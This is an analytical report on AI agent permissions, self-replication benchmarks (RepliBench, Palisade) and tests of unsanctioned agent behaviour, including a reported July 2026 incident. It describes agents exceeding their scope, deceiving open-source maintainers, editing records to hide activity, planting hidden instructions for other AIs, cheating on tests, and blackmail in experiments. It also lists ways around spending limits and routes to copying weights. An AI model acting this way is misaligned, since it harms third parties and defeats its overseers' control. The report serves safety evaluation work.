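Records matter because an agent's own account of its behaviour may be unreliable. In July, for example, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own commands. A log kept by the service that received the request would be harder to falsify. The Mitiga executive who criticised the October practices in TechRadar also wants records kept out of the agent's reach, along with narrow, short-lived credentials. "Tamper-evident" means only that a change will leave a trace, so somebody has to check the log for changes.

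### An agent with $200 to spend

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to buy a dataset of house prices and lets it spend $200, but the best dataset costs $350. The company follows the tenets, so the agent has its own identity and a token that expires that evening, and a payment service checks every purchase. The agent could try to get the other $150 in several ways.

| What the agent tries | What stops it | How it might still succeed |
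|---|---|---|
| Open a second spending account in the company's payment system | Traceable identity: the new account leads back to the same analyst and task, so both accounts share one limit | It opens an account on an outside website that the company's systems never see |
| Borrow a colleague's credential | Separate identities and minimal access: the credential works only with the colleague's key, and the agent can't open the colleague's files | It finds an old password that still works without a key |
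| Raise its own limit to $350 | Permission outside the model: the agent's token gives it no right to change spending rules | It exploits a flaw in the payment service |

The outside account is the most awkward of these. It gives the agent no more money, but a free trial for new customers might let it get the data without paying. To the seller, the agent is an unknown outside customer, the kind of case Booth and colleagues left for later. Identity checks by sellers make such accounts harder to open, and similar checks have obstructed models in tests of their ability to acquire resources.

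The agent could also ask the analyst, who might approve $350 for this one dataset. The record would then show who had agreed to it. A permission system should make asking easier than the other three routes, because a model trained to finish tasks has more reason to look for a way around a refusal if it cannot legitimately appeal.

Some overreach would pass every check. The agent might buy a smaller dataset for $60 and spend the remaining $140 on computing time from the same marketplace. It might choose a dataset whose licence forbids the company's intended use. If the $200 limit applies to each purchase, the agent could buy the $350 dataset in two halves at $175 each. If the limit resets every month and the agent takes out a subscription, the annual cost could reach:

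12 months × $200 = $2,400

The token's expiry doesn't help with the subscription, because the seller, not the agent, collects the later payments.

More precise permissions would stop most of this. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows permissions to specify an individual transaction. The analyst could authorise a single payment of up to $200, to a named seller, for a named dataset. The purchase of computing time would then fail. But she would have to find the dataset first, which was most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

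*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the same gap in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, where the agents could do more than their intended authority allowed. A reader commenting on NIST's August post put the objection more bluntly, writing, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

Restricting an agent's access limits the losses it can cause. An agent with a firm $200 spending limit can waste at most $200. If it had an analyst's own card instead, it could waste whatever the card allows, and its operator would have to rely on the model's good behaviour to prevent losses above $200.

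### How other technical standards treat the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The last entry is "rogue agents", meaning agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope in harmful ways. An attack may have started the change, but the entry concerns the agent's behaviour afterwards. It therefore covers some cases that the US agencies do not count as control incidents because an attacker gave the instruction.

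OWASP gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce cloud costs and deletes the company's backups. This is specification gaming by an agent with permission to delete data, so an identity check alone would not prevent it. OWASP's list covers the abuse of identities and privileges in a separate entry. The list is finished and public, but it catalogues risks for developers to consider and sets no thresholds that an agent could pass or fail.

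According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), replies to the January request cited the OWASP list, among other frameworks. Their most common requests included a NIST overlay for agents, a fixed policy layer, and agent identities with narrow credentials. The last two closely resemble the later tenets.

In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI overlays that would adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. One would cover single agents and another would cover systems of several agents. The catalogue already has controls for least privilege and for protecting audit records from alteration. An overlay could explain, for example, whether a helper agent needs its own account. Auditors currently have to decide this without guidance written for agents. The overlays are still only planned, but they could influence federal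 agencies more than a blog post about design tenets, because agencies have to apply controls from the catalogue to their systems.

ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is a finished international standard, published in 2023, that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI in general. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) applies it to agents by recommending that companies register each one, name an owner, review its access and retire it when nobody needs it. Temporary agents would expire automatically, and long-lived ones would keep their access only if it continued to be justified. These recommendations are an interpretation of a general standard. A company could have a well-run process for managing AI and still give a particular agent too large a budget.

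The European standards body ETSI published a technical specification on baseline security for AI systems, TS 104 223, in 2025. It also covers AI in general, but one of its provisions fits agents well. Under it, an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. The Coalition for Secure AI, a group of technology companies, issued more specific guidance in March, version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). It recommends a unique, short-lived identity for each agent, a way to revoke it, and audit trails.

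Apart from OWASP's entry, these texts barely discuss why an agent might seek more than it has. They treat the risk as excess access, which an auditor can find by comparing an agent's permissions with its task. That makes them easier to apply than a rule about misaligned objectives, but the audit doesn't show what the agent would do if it had an opportunity to get more.

### What current technology cannot yet do

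Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges existing standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. According to the August post, established standards can already provide short-lived tokens with narrow permissions inside a company. Consumer services are harder, because a shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using that customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage. NIST also notes that there may be no standards for how often an agent should consult a human, or about what.

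Agents that run on an employee's own computer are another weak point. They often use the employee's local account, so they act under that person's name and with all of their rights. NIST expects this practice to continue and suggests confining the agent to a sandbox on the machine.

The project's next steps are demonstrations in business and consumer settings. It will end with a practice guide in NIST's SP 1800 series, containing example systems built from commercial products and the details needed to copy them. The guide will be voluntary, so a company could still give its agent the analyst's password and card.

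## RepliBench: measuring whether a model can acquire money, compute and copies of itself

In April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a benchmark that measures how close models are to replicating autonomously. To do this, a model must obtain its own weights, run them on new machines and keep them running without human help. A $200 spending limit does little to contain an agent that can earn money elsewhere, rent its own server and carry on working there. An operator can stop a single agent by switching off its machine, but would have to find every copy of one that had spread. Some AI developers have therefore used replication as a warning sign in their safety frameworks.

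The testers tell the model to do each task, so RepliBench measures capability and not propensity.

### The replication tests of 2023

Tests of this kind go back to ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR. It had examined GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023, when it published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). Its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems.

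ARC Evals built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. According to *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, these ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers wrote that their tests could not rule out near-future agents having the full ability to acquire resources and copy themselves. The announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, describes the work as a pilot study.

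Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that the 12 tasks covered only parts of the self-replication process. In one task, the agent had to write another agent that used OpenAI's models over the internet. A copy made this way has a scaffold but no weights of its own, so OpenAI could disable it by closing its account. Twelve tasks are also too few to track progress closely, because each additional success raises the score by about eight percentage points.

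### Four domains and 86 tasks

Black and colleagues adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to everything that has to go wrong for it to happen. They started from a model that spreads across the internet and arrived at four domains, 20 task families and 86 individual tasks. One AI Security Institute web page lists 201 families, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the number, and another lists both 65 and 86 tasks. The examples below come from the institute's *RepliBench* announcement.

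| Domain | What the model needs to be able to do | Example of a task family |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or compute to run copies | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new machines | Deploy a copy, which must then be able to do the same |
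| Persistence | Keep its machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

All the tasks run in a sandbox, and the institute replaced outside services with simulations where it could. A model that opens a cloud account uses an imitation of the provider's website and receives confirmation codes by simulated email and text message. The payment companies and the people a model tries to persuade to give it money are also simulated. These precautions keep the testers from deceiving real companies or releasing a working copy of a model.

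### The results of April 2025

The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February. With ten tries per task, it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest variants, it reached that level in nine families.

Models did well where the task had a clear interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of the right size and pay in cryptocurrency. They could also get past simple security to copy model weights. They had more trouble getting past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running.

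The models' worst result was on a "Know Your Customer" check, which banks use to confirm a customer's identity. The task required a photograph of a face and a matching identity card, and every model failed. Some of the cards were little more than drawings of simple shapes. The institute expected this barrier to weaken soon because better image generators had come out after its tests.

Models sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of ability. Some claimed to have finished a task without having done anything, some noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped parts that seemed unethical or stopped early. A tester who counts all of these as inability will underestimate what the model could do with a different prompt or less training to refuse.

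### What "50% within ten tries" means

Researchers call this measure pass@10. It is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For this to equal 0.5, p has to be:

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

So a model can score 50% on pass@10 while failing about 14 tries out of 15. Pass@10 is therefore a generous measure, and whether it is the right one depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that one cloud provider turns away can try another, so ten tries may be too few. But an agent that sets off an alarm while copying its own weights may not get a second try, in which case the 6.7% success rate on a single try is the only relevant figure.

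*ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, not whether they can copy themselves, gave each agent three attempts per paper. For all seven models, the best score was significantly higher than the average across attempts.

The sum above can mislead, because a model's tries are not like tosses of a coin. A model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake ten times, and some tasks are much easier for it than others. Suppose two models both succeed in 5% of tries on average. The first has a 5% chance at every task, so within ten tries it solves:

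1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40% of them. The second always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, so it stays at 5% however often it tries.

A model that scores 50% within ten tries could therefore have an average success rate of anywhere from 6.7% to 50% per try. The rate is 50% if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Determining where a model lies in this range requires the results of the individual tries.

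### From under 5% to over 60%

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives later results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute did not name the models.

These figures can't be compared with the April ones because they are average success rates over ten repeats of each task, a stricter measure than pass@10. A model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.99% of the time. The 11 evaluations are also a subset, and the institute warns that all are simplified versions of the real actions.

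TakeoverBench, a third-party site that tracks such benchmarks, lists overall RepliBench results for seven models on its *Self-proliferation* page and cites the paper as its source. The scores rise from 13% for GPT-3.5 to 28% for GPT-4 and 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, yet the institute's figure for the best model of that period is under 5%. The two sources probably count different tasks or score them differently, so a RepliBench percentage means little without the task list and the scoring rule.

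Both sources show the upward trend, so it is much more reliable than any single number. But the latest published results appear to be from the third quarter of 2025, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since then.

The 60% average also combines very different results across domains. In 2025 the top models were best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

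### From single steps to a whole chain

An agent that wants to replicate has to get through all the steps in one attempt. If there are four steps, each succeeds 60% of the time, and they are independent, the whole chain succeeds with a probability of:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

That is 13%, much less alarming than 60%. To complete the chain half the time, the agent would need about 84% at every step.

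This sum can err in either direction. If the domains differ, the result is lower. With rates of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the average is still 60% but the chain succeeds only 7% of the time, and the institute's results look more like this than like four equal steps. If success at one step goes with success at the others, the result is higher. In the extreme case, the same 60% of attempts get through everything and the chain succeeds 60% of the time. Second tries help even more. An agent that can try each step twice has an 84% chance at each one:

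1 − 0.4² = 0.84

so its chance of completing the chain rises from 13% to about 50%.

The better method is to run the whole chain of steps and count how often it succeeds. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, did this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy then answered requests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, copied itself. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead.

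The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage.

| Stage | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse the task | 47 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control of the server | 30 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 9 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the copy | 9 | 26 | 34 |
| The copy answered | 9 (19%) | 6 (16%) | 29 (81%) |

Rates measured in this way can be multiplied safely. For Opus 4.5:

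37/37 × 32/37 × 26/32 × 6/26 = 6/37 ≈ 0.16

The result is exact even if the steps depend on each other, because each rate counts only the runs that reached that step. RepliBench's component scores don't guarantee an exact result, because the testers measure each ability separately.

However, the same table also supports testing components separately. Opus 4.5 gained control of the server every time and usually copied the weights, but 20 of the 26 copies it started never responded. With Opus 4.6, released three months later, only 5 of 34 copies failed at that stage. The final scores alone would have shown a jump from 16% to 81% without warning. The results for individual stages showed that Opus 4.5 was already competent at almost everything and was held back by one weak step. RepliBench showed a similar pattern in 2025, when a few hard tasks kept models from completing the whole process.

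The success rates depend on whether refusals are counted. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of its 40 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 72%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse but in only 15% of all runs, because it refused more than half the time. Excluding refusals is right for measuring capability, but it would exaggerate how often someone who simply asked these models to replicate would get a working copy.

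Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack the next server. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9% of the time from its first copy and 6% from its second, against different targets. If each copy had only one try, the chance of getting through all three servers would be:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Yet a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed three such hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction, moving from Canada to the United States, Finland and India. It had done better than the larger model on the first server, at 33%, which again shows how little a chain calculated for one model says about another.

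### What the scores say about the real world

According to the institute, a model that can't do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but success at all of them wouldn't prove that it can. A developer could cite a model's failures on the benchmark in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

Even this inference holds only "under the model we are considering", as the AI Security Institute puts it, and a real agent may find a route that the model leaves out. The agents in Palisade's experiment got their compute by breaking into a server, so they never needed money or an identity card. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at the identity check was therefore less reassuring than it looked. A human accomplice could also pass the check for the agent, and Black and colleagues wrote that replication might soon become possible "with human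 assistance". The benchmark has one fixed check, but an agent on the internet could look for a provider with a lax one.

In other ways the simulated services are probably too easy. A real cloud provider can review a new customer and close the account a week later, which a test that ends at sign-up will not show. *SOCK* (2025), a later replication benchmark, similarly criticizes earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and giving too little weight to limits on compute and the money to pay for it. RepliBench does test persistence, but nobody spends months trying to find the copies in its sandbox and shut them down.

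The absence of defenders is an even bigger problem for Palisade's results. Each server had a single, fairly simple flaw, login details where the agent could find them, and no web application firewall or intrusion detection. The agent also knew in advance which server to attack. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, compared such environments to "soft jelly". He thought the copying would expose the agent, since sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network is easy to notice.

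Air and colleagues had already answered part of this. Large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. O'Reilly's point is convincing for an ordinary office network but weaker for the places a copy could run, because machines with suitable graphics processors often belong to people who regularly move model files. Hugging Face needed two days to lock out OpenAI's agents in July 2026. At one hour per copy, that is enough time for 48 successive copies, if each finds another suitable server. Palisade thinks finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck, but it did not test this.

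Forecasts that leave out the bottleneck produce very large numbers of copies. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade used to extrapolate from the success rates and copying times it had measured. In the simulation, Opus made 13,000 copies in twelve hours with an unlimited supply of targets, which Palisade presents as an upper limit.

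A test result also goes out of date, even if the model's weights never change, because people keep building better scaffolds. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the new scaffold, the model could also match its old score while processing only about 13% as much text. The institute says it may still underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't train them further on the tasks. A safety case that relies on a model being unable to do something therefore needs a margin for such gains, and somebody has to repeat the tests after release.

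The margin would have to be larger if models underperformed on purpose. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for reasoning about deliberate underperformance and found none, although in a few cases models recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search would have missed a model that underperformed on purpose without writing down its reasoning.

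The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate by itself. When the institute launched RepliBench, it suggested that the main barrier to models escaping human control might be their capabilities rather than their motivations. Eight months later, it reported that success rates had passed 60% but that there was still no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The lack of attempts despite higher scores counts somewhat against the earlier suggestion, though the models were still weak at the later steps. It also offers little reassurance about cases where a person tells an agent to replicate, because the agent then needs no motive of its own.

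*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of an agent's propensity to replicate. The agent must keep a service running while an automated process regularly shuts parts of it down, and the testers watch whether the agent starts to copy itself.

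## Tests of what agents do without being asked

Tests of propensity measure how often an agent with an ordinary task takes a forbidden or out-of-scope option that is within its reach. In one such test, the agent's task is to keep a service running.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested capability by telling agents to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and its older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This shows how well each model attacks on request, but not whether it would attack a network without permission.

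To test what an agent does unasked, a tester might leave an administrator's password in a nearby folder and tell the agent to speed up a calculation using only its own account. If 7 of 100 agents log in as the administrator, the rate is 7%. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to count agents that read the password but don't use it. The tester should also check that the agent can do the job without the password. Otherwise the rate measures how agents respond to an impossible task, the situation many OpenAI agents were in before the Hugging Face break-in.

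AISI applied this kind of count to cheating in its hacking tests, which it defines as using an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models did not reliably admit cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so testers have to count actions rather than rely on what the models report.

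### The 122 runs of July 2026

Some of the best evidence on propensity came from a test of capability. In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with a new one. In 122 runs across seven models, each agent had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

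In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, while looking for a way into the simulated network. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

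The most serious actions were part of the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. When somebody publicly questioned its contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also tried to plant hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

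Nobody had been watching the agents with a monitor built for the test. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task and persisted when it proved difficult. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without going out of scope. But agents behaved similarly in other runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a task that seems impossible may make such behaviour more likely but isn't required for it. The agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. Their operator had given them the internet connection, so AISI does not call the incident an escape.

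### What 10 runs out of 122 can show

The observed rate is:

10 ÷ 122 ≈ 8.2%

Another 122 runs would probably give a slightly different number by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of runs n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

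(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082 and n = 122, this becomes:

(0.0977 ± 0.0512) ÷ 1.0315

or roughly 4.5% to 14.4%.

The calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, which made their own misconduct easier. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent runs would. If they provided only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

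The total also combines models that behaved very differently. Of the ten runs, nine were from Mythos 5 and one was from GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals below again assume independence.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
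| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% figure therefore depends on how often the institute ran each model. At the rates in the table, 122 runs of Mythos 5 alone would have produced about 26 with unsanctioned actions, and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would have produced three or four. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because each model had fewer than nine runs on average.

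The 8.2% rate also does not carry over to commercial use, because the agents had a hacking task, an open internet connection and no cyber classifiers, a combination that the public does not get. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face break-in suggested that a product's instructions and scaffold could reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold. A low rate can still matter at scale. If safeguards cut the rate to 0.082%, about 820 of every million comparable runs would still include unsanctioned actions. Most commercial tasks, such as summarising a meeting, are not comparable because they give an agent little reason to deceive a stranger.

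### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then built a test in which agents could repeat the July behaviour without affecting real people. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agents had no internet access, and the websites, developers and software projects they could attack were all simulated. The agents received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, which made the permitted methods seem ineffective from the start. The cyber classifiers were again off.

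Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published in September. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (corrupting software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

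GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator would want the model to ask, but a vague reply is a poor test of whether a clear refusal would have stopped the attack. The institute could find out by having the automated reply refuse permission.

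A completed attack also takes skill, so the two percentages mix propensity with capability. Suppose two models both attempt an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeds in 97% of its attempts but the other in only 21%:

0.30 × 0.97 ≈ 29%

0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 6%

Ability can't explain the whole gap, because AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general, not only completed attacks, more often than the older models. GPT-5.6 Sol's position above GPT-5.5 is also consistent with OpenAI's own tests of coding agents, which found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

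But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rank the other way round in another test, which OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

Both results can be true because a model's propensities depend on the situation. A model may have learned to leave outside systems alone when a task looks impossible, but still attack them after a long record of failures and a reply that sounds like permission. Developers can also work on failures they already know about, so a model may do well on a test based on the last incident and badly on a new one. AISI warned that testers must also find failures that earlier models never showed, and called this an open technical question. Until somebody runs both tests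 under matching conditions, neither percentage supports a general claim that one model is safer than the other.

### Changing one condition at a time

A single rate doesn't show what caused the behaviour, so a controlled study keeps the task the same, changes one condition, such as a deadline, and compares the rates.

*PropensityBench* (2025) uses pressure in this way. Models with safety training rarely choose a harmful option in a neutral setting, so the benchmark gives them strong incentives to take a shortcut. The model acts by calling simulated tools, so the tester can observe its actions instead of asking what it would do. Each scenario is a finite-state machine, a map of possible situations in which every tool call leads to the next situation. A language model helps write the scenarios, and ordinary software then checks that each map contains a route to completion. This check rules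 out impossible tasks, which complicated both the Hugging Face case and some of the July runs.

The benchmark's design makes it better at finding weaknesses than at predicting how often they will appear, because a model that yields to pressure from a severe deadline in the test may never face such a deadline in actual use.

*Propensity Inference* (2026), an AISI study, avoids absolute rates and measures how much each of 12 features of the environment changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. It expresses the changes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a feature doubles the odds. For rare behaviour, this nearly doubles the rate as well. A rate of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and doubling them gives:

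2 ÷ (2 + 99) ≈ 2.0%

Doubling the odds raises the rate by a smaller proportion when the behaviour is common. At a rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them raises the rate only to 67%.

The researchers divided the models into four groups by capability. In all four, instructions to pursue a goal, to act independently, or to avoid misaligned action affected behaviour. More capable models also reacted more strongly to conflicts between goals. Operators write the instructions, so they have a practical way to influence behaviour. The results also suggest caution about telling an agent to achieve its goal independently, a phrase many operators would consider harmless.

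Researchers can also keep the situation fixed and change the model. Anthropic took the transcript of the July attack, restarted it from one point and let different models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and three other models did so in 0–13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Since every model started from the same point, the difference must come largely from the models, though the transcript might also have contributed because only Mythos 5 was continuing its own work.

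The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point. If one run in 20 gets there, the overall rate is about:

0.05 × 0.83 ≈ 4%

Replays are efficient because testers don't have to wait for a rare situation to arise. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, they also need to know how often agents reach that situation.

### Money, computing power and permissions

Most of these tests count cheating or attacks. Published rates for agents that obtain money or computing power unasked are much scarcer.

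The closest measure in 2026 may be OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments. OpenAI looked for potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions and excessive access, and found them significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol. But this category also includes data loss and the circumvention of controls, so the improvement may have little to do with purchases or permissions. Operators also can't tell from a comparison with an older model how many unapproved purchases to expect.

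Agents in the July runs did acquire some resources. Accounts under false identities gave them access that nobody had authorised, and later agents reused these accounts. The accounts were useful because they could help an agent finish its task, as the argument about instrumental convergence predicts.

A dedicated test could use the slow calculation from the rented-server example. The tester would give the agent a payment card reserved for software licences, set a relaxed deadline in half the runs and a tight one in the other half, and count unauthorised server rentals. Such tests need many runs. Suppose the true rates were 2% with the relaxed deadline and 6% with the tight one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly:

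(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 372

runs with each deadline, or about 750 in total. If each run lasts several hours, this is an expensive way to learn about one model and one temptation.

### Contrived scenarios

Many critics doubt that artificial scenarios show much about how models behave in ordinary use. A tester can keep adding pressure and removing alternatives until almost any model does something wrong, so the result may reflect the tester's ingenuity. Well-known experiments from 2025 are open to this criticism because they include scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, added four more kinds of failure: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. These cases show that the problem is wider than blackmail, but they are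 also experimental, so they don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

The objection is weaker against the July runs, because nobody had designed them to tempt an agent into deceiving people. The institute had provided internet access for downloading tools, but the agents used it for another purpose. The conditions were still unusual, but they were standard for the institute's cyber testing at the time.

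Artificial test scenarios don't always produce misconduct. In November 2025 AISI tested whether three Claude models would sabotage AI safety research and found no instance of it. The institute cautioned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when it was confident of succeeding, and that its method might miss this.

Contrived tests are most useful for comparisons. A crash test at a fixed speed can show that one car protects its driver better than another, even though it doesn't predict how many people will die on the roads. But a comparison may hold only for the kind of situation the tester chose, as the conflicting rankings of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show.

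### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects somebody to check its work, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. The measured rate can therefore be too low or too high.

Suppose an agent would misbehave in 5% of real tasks and recognises 40% of tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, the tester will observe:

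0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 3%

If it instead treats those tests as a game and misbehaves in 20% of them, the tester will observe:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 11%

The same agent could therefore look safer than it is, or more than twice as dangerous. AISI considered this the main limitation of its September result, because GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation.

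Hiding such signs is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Real targets don't fully solve the problem, because a model can mistake them for simulated ones. The technical report on the July incident, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model understood that its targets were real. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its own records, the test instructions wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation. What a model believes about its targets matters for judging its motives, but an attack on real targets affects real people either way.

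Testers can rely less on artificial situations by watching agents do real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before making an earlier Mythos model more widely available to its staff as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. However, such monitoring finds a problem only after an agent has had the opportunity to cause harm.

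### Misunderstood limits

An agent may also cross a boundary because it doesn't understand where the boundary is. This was possible under the July instructions. They listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but OpenAI notes that they didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. The institute acknowledged that it also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

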